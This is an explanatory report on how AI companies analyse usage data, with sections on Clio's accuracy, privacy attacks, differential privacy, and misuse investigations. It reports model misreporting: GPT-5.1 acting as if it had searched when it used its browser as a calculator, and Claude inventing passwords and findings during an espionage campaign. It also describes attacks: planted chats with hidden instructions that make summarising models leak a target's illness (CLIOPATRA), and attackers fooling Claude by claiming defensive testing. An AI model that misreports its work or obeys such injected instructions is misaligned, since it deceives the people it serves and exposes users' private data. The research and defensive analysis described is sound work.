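To test Clio, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 chats across 15 languages and 20 broad categories. Clio summarised and clustered the chats, then assigned each cluster to a category. It put 94 percent of the chats in the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92 percent in every language. On a second set of chats, about harmful topics, accuracy was 84 percent. The researchers attributed this drop partly to Claude's evasiveness, which probably also made the test chats worse.

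They also checked 200 real conversations by hand and found that 96 percent of the summaries were accurate. The most common fault was leaving out some of the user's requests from a long conversation. When they reviewed the clusters, they found that about 3 percent of the conversations in each one didn't clearly belong.

These are good results for sorting conversations by topic, but identifying a new discovery is harder. In the main test, the researchers supplied the 20 categories in advance, and each contained nearly a thousand chats. A discovery belongs to a category that nobody has named yet and may contain very few chats. When Clio created the categories itself, most were sensible, but it put many chats about geopolitics under a heading that combined complex topics with technology troubleshooting. Anthropic has since warned that the published accuracy figures have not been validated for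 facets that involve judging Claude's behaviour or a user's mood.

Each conversation gets only one description, so the description may leave out something a user discovers on the fifth request after starting with a routine question. Anthropic estimates that about 10 percent of conversations in the Claude app in May 2026 covered more than one topic.

Clio is cheap to run. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that it costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, at 2024 prices. Answering the facet question accounts for $45 of that, so adding a second question would roughly double the cost. They assumed an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation. Coding sessions can be far longer, but even at 100,000 tokens each, having Haiku read 100,000 of them would have cost about $2,500.

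### What Clio has caught

Anthropic uses Clio for research and for safety, under different rules. In safety runs it leaves out the minimum cluster size and the privacy audit, because staff may be looking for a single dangerous account. The few employees who can trace the results to accounts may also read conversations that the company has flagged. They don't ban anyone based on a cluster alone.

In one safety run, Clio grouped requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic from many accounts. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. It also removed a set of accounts that all used the same elaborate prompt to get sexually explicit role-play, and others that were reselling access to Claude. Some of these users had varied their text enough to get past software that looks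 for matching strings, but Clio could still group them because it compares meanings.

Clio also helped Anthropic watch for surprises after a launch. In October 2024 the company released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer's desktop. Its staff knew they couldn't foresee every risk, so they ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude was controlling a computer. Tamkin and colleagues report that the safety team used the results to understand the harms better, improve its safeguards and act against some accounts. They don't describe any unexpected uses, but they give more detail about how Anthropic used Clio before that year's US elections. Most of the activity it stopped then was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibited.

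A third use was to find gaps in Anthropic's safety classifiers. Claude rated how concerning conversations from a sample of 500,000 were, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the team compared each cluster's average rating with how often the classifiers flagged its conversations. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers were often wrong. They flagged requests for help with a CV and questions from Dungeons & Dragons players about a creature's combat statistics, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

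Hardly any of these were discoveries about what Claude can do. The spammers and resellers used abilities that Anthropic already knew about, and the classifier errors were faults in a separate system. The shared role-play prompt comes closest, since somebody thought the technique worth using on many accounts. Translation might be another, if people chose it to avoid the filters, but a missed flag doesn't mean that Claude gave them what they wanted. The computer-control run may have revealed a new ability, but the published account is too vague to tell. The list is also limited as evidence of what users discover, because a safety team looks for abuse and will mostly find that.

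Research runs can come closer to showing what a model can do. In a later study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers did. The share of sessions spent on debugging fell by almost half over seven months. These findings show a lot about how well the tool works for people who aren't programmers, although Anthropic already knew that Claude could write code.

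### How common a discovery has to be

Anthropic doesn't publish the minimum size of a cluster, so take 50 conversations as an illustration. In a sample of 250,000, a technique then has to appear in

50 / 250,000 = 1 / 5,000

of all conversations before it can form a cluster of its own. If people have 100 million conversations in the period, that is 20,000 uses. Even then, the sample will contain at least 50 of them only about half the time. For a 95 percent chance, there would have to be about 25,000 uses.

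This calculation also assumes that Clio puts all 50 conversations in the same cluster. If the genealogist's technique caught on equally among people reading old registers, doctors' notes, damaged labels and faded receipts, a facet about tasks would split their conversations into four clusters. Each cluster's title would describe what most of its conversations had in common, so it would leave out the technique. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to release, so even conversations that appear in a released cluster may share its title with unrelated ones.

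Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't pick out rare patterns, even when these could have serious consequences, as one case of extreme misuse might. But "rare" covers much more than single cases, since 10,000 people could use a technique without Clio showing it. A discovery can also take just one conversation, as Liam Price's proof did. The researchers keep their values of k secret because these would help people work out how much coordinated activity they could get away with before it formed a distinct cluster.

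The limit is likely to rise for outside researchers. To protect privacy, Anthropic plans to substantially increase the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies. If the minimum in the example rose from 50 to 150, a technique would need 60,000 uses.

A larger sample would help, but the main obstacle is reviewing the results, not money. At the 2024 prices, running all 100 million conversations through Clio would cost about $49,000, and 50 uses would then be enough. But with 100 conversations in each cluster, there would be a million clusters. Someone would have to notice that one of the cluster titles described something new, and discoveries already tend to get lost at that step.

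Narrowing the search first is probably better. Clio can screen conversations with a yes-or-no question, as Anthropic did to find discussions of US politics. If 2 million of the 100 million conversations concern biology, and Clio samples 250,000 of those, a technique needs only about 400 uses to reach the minimum of 50 in the sample. But the developer must guess the right field. This is easier after a launch, because the developer at least knows which feature is new.

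Continuous sampling may also help. Anthropic (2026) describes a newer system that samples conversations every day, so researchers can study daily or even hourly changes in usage. If a technique spreads after a popular post, its sudden growth might stand out even if its monthly total would look minor. The technique would still have to meet the minimum size.

### Three outside groups choose the questions

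Anthropic (2026) believes that the Clio studies by Stanford, Oxford and METR in spring 2026 were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data. Anthropic could check the results for accuracy, privacy problems, confidential information and details that would help people break its rules, but it had no other say in what the groups published.

The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. A developer that assumes people bring only low-stakes work to its model will test for the wrong mistakes. In nearly three quarters of conversations, the user set the direction and Claude assisted.

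Researchers at Oxford studied how people feel while they use Claude. In early results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. It is hard to know which came first, because Claude may cheer people up or may respond warmly to people who are already cheerful.

METR's study is the most relevant to new abilities. METR had Claude estimate how long each coding task would have taken without AI, then compared the estimates with the time people spent. The preliminary results suggest that newer models save considerably more time. When METR checked Claude's estimates against completion times from an earlier study of software developers, the two were correlated. An AI developer could use this method to notice that a new model had become much better in practice, but would need other facets to find out which tasks it had improved at.

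The pilot also showed how easily a badly worded question can mislead. Anthropic's researchers revise their questions over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't do this on Claude conversations, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They practised instead on WildChat, a public dataset of about a million chatbot conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They could read these conversations and check Claude's answers.

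But WildChat is a poor substitute for current Claude traffic. Many of its users wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) analysed a WildChat sample in which about two thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages. Some of the groups' questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic dropped one of Oxford's facets because it suspected that a badly phrased prompt had distorted the results.

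One common mistake is to ask a question that doesn't apply to most conversations. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a facet about users' attitudes to running. Claude might decide that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is sedentary. Similarly, a facet that asks what Claude did wrong will produce a fault for every conversation, including the many in which nothing went wrong. Asking Clio what new ability each conversation revealed would produce an ability for all 250,000 conversations, whether or not they revealed one. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable".

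Cluster titles can also exaggerate. Clio's instructions include a slight preference for clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This is useful when staff are looking for abuse, but in other work it can lead Clio to label agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy", or a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence".

Two runs on the same conversations also produce different clusters. This makes it harder for a developer to compare usage before and after a launch, because a cluster that seems new may only be a different grouping of the same kinds of conversations. The developer could run Clio twice on the earlier sample and count how many "new" clusters appear in the second run. If there are 200, finding 220 after the launch is weak evidence that usage has changed. Anthropic advises counting with fixed categories and using the open-ended clusters to understand what each category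 contains.

Anthropic's staff read every open-ended cluster before the company released the results. They redacted or removed 1.9 percent of the clusters in the Stanford study, 3.3 percent in Oxford's (not counting the facet they had dropped) and 1.8 percent in METR's. These clusters contained less than 5 percent of the conversations in each study. Anthropic told the researchers what had changed and why, so the effect on their overall findings was probably small.

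The missing clusters may be the most relevant to user discoveries, though. Anthropic shared most descriptions of what rule-breakers were trying to do, but withheld those that explained how they had got around its safeguards. Enough people were using these techniques for them to show up in a summary, which is better evidence that Clio can find techniques than anything in the 2024 paper. Anthropic usually passes such results to its safeguards team. It hasn't said how many of the removed clusters described a technique, or whether any of the techniques were new to the company.

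### OpenAI's search for worsening moods

OpenAI's method is based on the idea that people react when a model fails them, even if they never complain. Sheahan used reasoning models, which she calls AI judges, to search old ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood got worse. For each one, a judge assessed whether something ChatGPT did might explain the change, and quoted passages as evidence. The judges then grouped the faults by theme.

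In one conversation, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where its centre was. ChatGPT confidently described a different earthquake, using outdated sources. The user questioned the answer several times, and each time ChatGPT insisted there was no sign of a recent earthquake in the area. A topic summary might have filed it under questions about earthquakes. The judge detected the user's repeated objections and identified the sources as wrong. Quotations like the judges' make a diagnosis easier to check than a Clio title does, but they also reveal more of what people wrote.

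Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. That makes mood a useful clue, though not a strong one. Say that 2 percent of other conversations contain a violation, 4 percent of those with a worsening mood do, and the mood worsens in one conversation out of ten. The share of all violations that the search can reach is then

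(0.1 × 0.04) / (0.1 × 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.18.

The judges can filter out the many conversations where the user was upset about something else, but they can't find the other 82 percent of violations because they never check the conversations that contain them.

Sheahan tested the judges on a mixture of harmless and faulty conversations that human experts had labelled. GPT-5 found more of the real faults than o3 and raised fewer false alarms, and o3 did better than o1. This suggests that the method will improve as models do. The judges also identified differences between OpenAI's models, such as GPT-5's cooler tone, without instructions on what to look for. This is reassuring about the method, although the differences were already known.

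OpenAI has also tried to work out how rare an unknown fault can be before its audits miss it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding faults before a model's launch. The researchers take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. AI models then audit the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.

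The researchers know of only one significant new kind of misbehaviour that appeared in ChatGPT during the period they studied, from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, which they call "calculator hacking". Few users would have noticed, since the answer might well be right. The researchers later applied their method to GPT-5.1 and found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release.

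After GPT-5.4 came out, an audit of about 700,000 samples of real use found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues assume that the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times. If so, and if there are no more than ten new kinds, they can be 95 percent confident that none occurs more often than about once in 35,000. That would be about 2,900 cases in 100 million, far fewer than the 25,000 in the Clio example. But the assumption is strong, and the evidence for it comes from a single, fairly common fault, calculator hacking, which still occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, 12 times the limit.

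Finding a fault that someone has already described takes much less data. Sheahan and Carroll point out that if a fault has a true rate of 0.003 percent, a sample of 100,000 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one case.

Clio needs enough similar cases to form a cluster, but a model told what to look for can recognise a single case. So if a user reports a strange fault, the developer can search its logs for that fault and learn roughly how common it is, even when no general summary would have revealed it. Developers can also sample conversations more selectively. OpenAI describes a method called LASER that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating.

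### Searching for abilities instead of faults

A search for worsening moods will seldom find a new ability, because a user is more likely to be pleased when ChatGPT solves a problem that no model could solve before. Some abilities are unwelcome, though. A person who pasted in their own anonymous essay and saw the model name them as its author, as Kelsey Piper did on purpose, might become upset enough for a judge to examine the conversation.

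The judges also have the Model Spec as a standard for faults, so they can check whether an answer broke a rule. There is no similar list of everything a model can't do, and a judge that reads an impressive answer can't easily tell whether last year's model would have given the same one.

A developer could instead search for surprise, by checking whether the user in each conversation seemed amazed by what the model had done. Most of the results would be false alarms. If 25 conversations in a sample of 250,000 contain both a real discovery and a surprised user, and the search finds all of them but also flags 1 percent of the rest, the developer gets about 2,525 conversations, of which only about one in a hundred is what it wanted.

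A developer could then reverse the replay method of Williams and colleagues by giving the same requests to the previous model. If the old model can handle 95 percent of the false alarms, discarding those leaves about 125 false alarms alongside the 25 discoveries. An expert could reasonably check these 150 cases, and one in six would be a real discovery. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published a search like this.

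Replaying works best for requests that a model can answer from the text alone. OpenAI's replays underestimated by a factor of 21 how often GPT-5.4 would engage in calculator hacking, and the researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the real product. If an old model fails on a replayed coding task because a file is missing, the new model's success will look like a new ability. For tasks like that, the developer would have to rebuild the user's files and tools, or have a person set up a similar task and try both models.

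## Whether usage summaries leak private information

Clio protects users mainly with three filters: its ban on names in descriptions, its minimum cluster size and its final privacy audit. Anthropic doesn't expect any of them to be perfect. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the three filters misses one private detail in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one detail in a thousand gets through:

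0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. This is good evidence that Clio seldom exposes people by accident, although the sample was small. If the conversations formed 100 clusters, and 3 percent of Clio's clusters generally contained private information, the audit would still have had about a 5 percent chance of finding none. The filters' mistakes may also not be independent, especially if someone tries to cause them.

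### An attack with planted chats

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack that gets past all of Clio's filters. Peter Kairouz works at Google and helped develop Urania, Google's alternative to Clio, so the team isn't neutral, but the paper describes the method in enough detail for others to repeat it.

The researchers ran their own copy of Clio, so they put no real user at risk. They took 1,000 random conversations from WildChat and added an invented one in which a person describes symptoms and mentions a past illness. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, and tries to find out which of 47 diseases they have had.

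The attacker plants chats that resemble the target's so that Clio will group them together. The planted chats contain hidden instructions that make Clio's models reveal the target's medical history in the summary. Clio's minimum cluster size is meant to keep individuals from being identified, but it gives little protection if the attacker wrote all the other chats in the cluster.

When Clio ran on Claude models, the attacker named the right disease for 39 percent of 100 targets. Claude's guesses from age, gender and symptom alone, without the summaries, would have been right for 22 percent. When the attacker named a disease only if it appeared in a matching summary, they gave an answer for 17 of the 100 targets and were right every time. Guessing would have been right for only 4 of those 17. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 65 percent, but this comes from running Clio on Alibaba's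 Qwen models, and Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for Claude.

The attack gets much harder as the sample grows, because the planted chats are less likely to end up in the target's cluster. An attacker who knew five symptoms could expose 26 percent of targets with 1,000 chats, 8 percent with 10,000, and 2 percent with 100,000. The attacker still gave no wrong answers at the largest size, but this is weak evidence on its own, because it covers only two of the 100 targets and an attacker guessing from five symptoms would get both right about 28 percent of the time. The more convincing evidence is that the attacker read the disease in a published summary rather than guessing.

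Clio's privacy auditor is a model that rates each finished summary from 1 to 5 and removes those that score 1 or 2. Across four families of models, the attack produced 163 summaries that gave away a target's disease, and the auditor removed none of them. It gave more than half of them the top score. Its stated reasons were that they contained no names and that age and gender are common information. Replacing the auditor with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, didn't help. The auditor judges each summary in isolation, so it can't account for an outsider who already has the details needed to connect the summary to a person.

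A human reviewer might notice a cluster that describes one patient, so the researchers also tried a version of the attack whose summaries looked like ordinary requests about a medical topic. With Claude models, this version exposed 25 percent of targets, compared with 26 percent for the undisguised version.

Anthropic's list of privacy harms now includes learning that a particular person has a serious medical condition, although Anthropic arguably never promised that Clio would hide illnesses. Clio's prompts forbid names, places, contact details and other proper nouns, and Claude 3 Haiku left the disease in 49 percent of its descriptions before any attack began. The researchers also tried to extract secret access keys, which Clio's rules clearly cover. They invented programmers who pasted keys into their chats, and extracted 56 percent of the keys. This test favoured the attacker, because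 each programmer had asked Claude to reproduce the key exactly.

Annamalai and colleagues think similar attacks could work on systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, but they haven't tried them. OpenAI's system sorts chats under fixed labels and publishes only totals that cover at least 100 users. An attacker therefore has no free text to manipulate, but OpenAI also can't learn about a use that isn't on its list of labels.

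### Fake email addresses in 3,000 chats

Summaries can also leak without an attacker if they quote what people wrote. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured this with canaries, made-up strings that nobody could produce by chance. Mehta generated 3,000 short conversations on 24 topics and planted fake email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses and unusual phrases in many of them. Software then clustered the conversations and described each cluster by quoting examples from it.

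Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries (planted strings), 50 (96 percent) leaked at least one. But only 51 of the 1,835 canaries (2.8 percent) appeared in a summary. The first figure should concern a company about to publish the summaries, because nearly all of them need fixing, but a user whose address is in the data has a fairly small chance of seeing it published.

Mehta then deleted clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and had software remove anything that looked like an identifier. No canaries leaked after that, although the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. This is weaker evidence of privacy than it seems, because the software had patterns for the kinds of strings he had planted. It would probably miss a description like "the only vet in our village". CanaryBench gives a good reason not to quote users in summaries, but it doesn't test Clio, which doesn't quote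 them.

### What an outside team found in Anthropic's data

Before Anthropic published the results of the Stanford, Oxford and METR studies, it gave the clusters to privacy researchers at Imperial College London. They had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with the offer of more, to try to identify users or cause any other harm on Anthropic's list. Anthropic reports that they failed to identify anyone.

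The team did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the tool. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the tool and the link doesn't expose any of them. It still plans to make descriptions less likely to repeat such phrases, and to try the team's method on future data before releasing it.

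Anthropic's threat model, the document that sets out which attacks it tries to prevent, covers four harms:

- linking a named person to their use of Claude
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person
- learning such a fact about a small group, such as one local congregation
- connecting an organisation to something it hasn't made public

The document adopts the European Data Protection Board's three tests of anonymity. It assumes a competent attacker who has the best AI models, knows Clio's prompts and can search all public information. It also treats some facts as needing more protection than others. Narrowing a cluster to 20 real people matters much less if they all like swimming than if they have all asked how to leave their partner.

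Anthropic considers planted chats possible but impractical. It doesn't reveal which dates a study covered until afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant chats or what question they had to fit. The chats would then have to be picked in random sampling, end up in the right cluster, and pass automated and human review.

A rough calculation supports Anthropic on sampling. Suppose people have 100 million conversations during a study and Clio samples 250,000 of them, or one in 400. An attacker who needs 49 planted chats in the sample has to plant about 20,000, and there is still only a 1 in 400 chance that the sample includes the target's conversation. If the attack then works 2 percent of the time, as it did with 100,000 chats, it succeeds once in

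400 / 0.02 = 20,000

attempts. Few people would go to that much trouble to learn about someone's illness.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that letting outsiders design studies changes who might attack. A researcher, or somebody the researcher knows, could learn a study's question and timing in advance and might have a reason to misuse them. They also cite an Anthropic report on misuse as evidence that malicious users already send very large numbers of conversations. They argue that an audit is most informative if it assumes an attacker stronger than the one who seems most likely today.

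*CLIOPATRA* correctly argues that the Imperial team's result doesn't rule out its attack. The team worked only with finished clusters and could not plant anything. Its failure to identify anyone is evidence that those particular clusters are safe to publish. *CLIOPATRA* is evidence that Clio's filters can fail under attack. Inside knowledge would solve an attacker's timing problem but not the sampling problem.

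However, sampling protects people much less in a narrow study. In the earlier biology example, Clio samples 250,000 of 2 million conversations, or one in eight. The attacker then needs to plant only about 400 chats, and if the success rate stays at 2 percent, one attempt in 400 works. A developer that narrows a study to find rare discoveries should therefore use a larger minimum cluster size or publish less of the result.

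### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any one conversation can influence what a developer publishes. Let M be a procedure that turns conversations into published results and involves some chance, usually because it adds random noise to counts. Let x and x′ be two sets of conversations that are identical except that one of them contains an extra conversation. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

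Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

Under differential privacy, any result must be almost as likely without your conversation as with it. The number ε (epsilon), also called the privacy budget, sets how close the two likelihoods must be, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. A second number, δ (delta), allows for rare failures and is typically around one in a million.

Say an attacker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that your conversation about an illness is in the data. If δ is zero, then whatever the developer publishes, the attacker can become at most

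e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

certain that it is. With ε = 0.04, that is 51 percent, so the attacker has learned practically nothing. With ε = 1 it is 73 percent, and with ε = 5 it is more than 99 percent, which is hardly a promise at all. These are worst cases, and a real attacker may do much worse. If a developer publishes several results about the same conversations, their budgets add up.

The promise holds even if an attacker knows the method and all the other conversations. It also doesn't depend on a language model following its instructions, because ordinary code adds the noise.

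### How Urania summarises conversations

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, built a system like Clio that satisfies this definition. It works in five steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation in a sentence, and another turns the sentence into an embedding, much as in Clio.
2. A noisy version of k-means chooses the cluster centres. The system assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but never publishes these assignments.
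3. The system counts the conversations in each cluster, adds noise to the count, and drops the cluster if the result is too small.
4. For a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords.
5. A model writes the cluster's title and description from those keywords alone. It never sees a conversation.

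The genealogist who had Claude compare doubtful letters would probably contribute keywords like "history" and "translation". Her village can't appear in the title unless the model in the last step guesses it, and her technique can't appear because the list has no keyword for it.

Urania can build its keyword list from the conversations themselves, but then it accepts only words that appear in enough of them. By Liu and colleagues' formula, if each conversation supplies five words, with δ = one in a million and ε = 1, a word that appears in 66 conversations has about an even chance of being accepted. With ε = 0.1, it needs to appear in about 540 for the same chance. These thresholds don't depend on sample size, so a developer can get rarer words accepted by analysing more conversations.

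Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of a million chats and compared its topics with those from a simplified version of Clio. With a total privacy budget of about 17, Urania covered 72 percent of the topics. With a budget of about 5, it covered only 8 percent, and the number of clusters fell from roughly 3,700 to 300. Even 5 is a large budget by the calculation above, so Urania lost most of the detail at that setting without giving users a strong privacy guarantee.

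The titles also became vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", which doesn't show what the user asked about. A language model that compared the two systems' summaries still picked Urania's 62 to 70 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that human judges would care more about the lost detail.

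Urania makes planted chats less useful to an attacker. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version that ran on Claude models with ε = 25, they identified the disease correctly 48 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for Clio. The noise sometimes put a disease in the summary that nobody in the cluster had mentioned, so the attacker could no longer trust what it contained. With ε = 50, the attacker was right 65 percent of the time. Both values of ε are far too large to guarantee much privacy, so the noise helped more here than the formal guarantee implies.

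Liu and colleagues' own leak test shows why it matters who the attacker is. They checked whether summaries of 100 invented chats revealed that one of the chats was about a sensitive medical topic. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection, their simplified version of Clio scored 0.58 and Urania scored 0.53. A developer that ran only this test might conclude that Clio hardly leaks, but the test did not include the planted chats that made *CLIOPATRA* so effective.

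### Google's attempts to recover the detail

Google has since tried to get more detail for the same privacy budget. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) replaces embeddings and noisy k-means with noisy keyword counts. A model proposes topics based on the counts, and then a model sorts each conversation into one of them. If the budget is tiny, few keywords remain and the topics become broader, but they still make sense. In the extreme case, the model sees no keywords and lists the topics it would expect, which protects everyone perfectly but can't reveal anything new.

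Human raters generally preferred CALLIOPE's results to Urania's. CALLIOPE costs more, about $175 compared with $40 for a dataset of a million short texts, because a model has to process each text several times, but that is still cheap for a large developer. A harder problem is that it analyses a fixed batch of conversations, while a developer watching for discoveries after a launch would want to keep adding new topics as they appear. Cohen and colleagues say that nobody yet has a good way to do this without using up the privacy budget.

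*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of questions an analyst wants answered. The system works out which attributes matter, such as the user's task and the format they asked for, and releases a table of artificial records with roughly the same statistics as the real ones. In a test, an AI agent answered questions about WildChat correctly 53 to 63 percent of the time using only what SHIP had released, and 6 or 7 percent of the time using only what Urania had released.

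Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is a little unfair to Urania, because they designed SHIP for this task and Urania for open-ended exploration. SHIP suits a developer that already knows what to ask, such as how often people in each profession ask for tables. It may do worse with a technique that has several steps in order. When the researchers asked for the sequence of topics in each conversation, SHIP failed to recover the longer sequences because few conversations share exactly the same one.

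### Two million Nano Banana conversations

Google has also used Urania on its own users' conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, November 2026) examines how people used the Nano Banana image models in early 2026. The researchers analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations from around the world, containing 5.2 million prompts, without looking at any image or reading any individual prompt. The study has a total budget of at most 0.04, the strongest protection in the example above.

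Random sampling probably explains much of this low figure, because an attacker can't be sure that the researchers used a particular conversation at all. If a study includes each conversation with probability q, a budget of ε falls to

ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)).

If 1% of conversations are sampled (q = 0.01, an invented figure), a privacy budget of 1.6 falls to about 0.04. This reduction is valid only if nobody finds out which conversations were in the sample.

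The study produced about 800 clusters in five categories: social and viral pictures, branding, product images, architecture, and educational or technical material. Many cluster titles are specific, such as "Playful Baldness Transformations in Image Editing" and "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores", so strong differential privacy doesn't always lead to vague titles. With millions of conversations about one kind of task, the noise added for privacy is small compared with the counts.

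For each cluster, the researchers also measured how often people asked for 21 features, such as a new background or different lighting. Nearly 80 percent of the conversations in the social and viral clusters involved pictures of people, while jokes and memes were among the rarest requests. In those clusters, users were about twice as likely to start again with nearly the same prompt as to ask for a small change. That could be useful to Google, since it may mean people don't trust the model to change one thing and leave the rest alone. Relatively few branding requests were for brands that Gemini recognised, which suggests some people were designing logos and leaflets for new businesses.

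The study also found many uses that got less attention than the viral pictures, including chemistry diagrams, repair guides and vocabulary aids for language learners. In one group of conversations, users asked for illustrated instructions for Photoshop and similar programs. These requests are some evidence against the idea, popular in the press when Nano Banana came out, that the model would simply replace such software.

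The researchers can't say which of these uses are new because they have no conversations from before the model's launch to compare. They think the pictures of people hugging their younger selves are probably new, because earlier models struggled to keep a face recognisable. They also couldn't check Urania's classifications by reading a sample. Urania worked only from text, so if someone uploaded two photos and wrote "make this look like this", it had almost no information about the request. It also couldn't assess the quality of the resulting picture.

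The promise also covers each conversation rather than each person. If someone has 50 conversations about the same thing, the budgets can add up to 50 × 0.04 = 2, and an attacker could go from 50 to 88 percent certain that the person was in the data. Liu et al. and Cohen et al. both list protection for a person's whole history as future work.

Urania grouped the leisure conversations into clusters, and the researchers kept only those whose titles matched viral trends they already knew from the press, social media and blogs. This was reasonable for comparing viral pictures with other uses, but the researchers would have discarded any cluster that revealed a user discovery no journalist or blogger had noticed.

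A developer looking for discoveries could instead start with the clusters that match no known trend, and could investigate them without reading anyone's conversations. Tucker-Ray and colleagues tried out the trend for Rembrandt-style portraits by applying a publicly posted prompt to a photo of a team member. There may be no public prompt for an unfamiliar cluster, but staff could write several based on the cluster's title and see what the model does.

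## Investigating malicious accounts

When a developer suspects someone of using its model for crime or spying, a few of its staff may read that person's conversations. They see the exact prompts, the model's answers and what the user tried next, so they can learn things about the model that a summary would leave out. OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish some of their findings in threat-intelligence reports, and Google published one in 2026 on attempts to copy AI models.

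### From first suspicion to ban

An investigation can start with an automatic block, a tip or a search by the developer's own staff. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) has examples of all three. In May, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Because the work was meant to take place at a military institute, staff looked further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner tipped Anthropic off about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Staff also searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

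Someone usually has to read the conversations, because single requests often look innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be harmless or abusive depending on the context. Anthropic had this problem with a buyer in Moscow who used Claude to write to suppliers. Each email looked like routine business, but the buyer's briefings to their director openly described how to get around European trade controls.

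A researcher using Clio would probably have seen only a cluster about supplier emails. Clio's safety runs let a few staff trace results to accounts, but an investigator can also follow one user over weeks. For example, Anthropic could tell that a group in Yemen had test-fired a guided rocket, because the group returned to Claude within hours to work out why the test had failed.

Investigators next look for other accounts that belong to the same people. In one case they connected about 70 seemingly independent news sites to a single account, partly because the sites shared hosting. In another, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team that was building software for attack drones. Eight of the accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance jobs. Anthropic's policy in such cases is to ban every account it can link, which can affect harmless work too.

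The developer then warns victims, the authorities and other companies where it thinks appropriate, adjusts its safeguards and may publish the case. Banned users often return. The operator of the platform for life scientists was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

### Extortion and espionage in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and extort money. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped break into networks, chose which data to take, estimated how much each victim might pay and wrote the ransom notes. The Japan Times (2025) and one passage of Anthropic's report give the demands as $75,000 to $500,000, but another passage of the report mentions demands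 above $500,000.

Anthropic doesn't compare this with its earlier test results, but it argues that cases like this call for new ways to evaluate cyber threats, because an attacker's skill no longer limits how complex an attack can be. Its earlier tests therefore probably didn't measure how far one person could get with Claude's help over a whole operation. After banning the accounts, the company began developing a classifier for this kind of activity, added another detection method and gave technical details to partners.

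A month later Anthropic noticed a larger operation, which it attributes to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted roughly 30 companies and government agencies and broke into a few of them. The group split its attacks into small tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, and told Claude that the work was defensive testing. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, using Claude to help analyse the data.

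Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. A test that measured only how often Claude found a way in would not have revealed this weakness.

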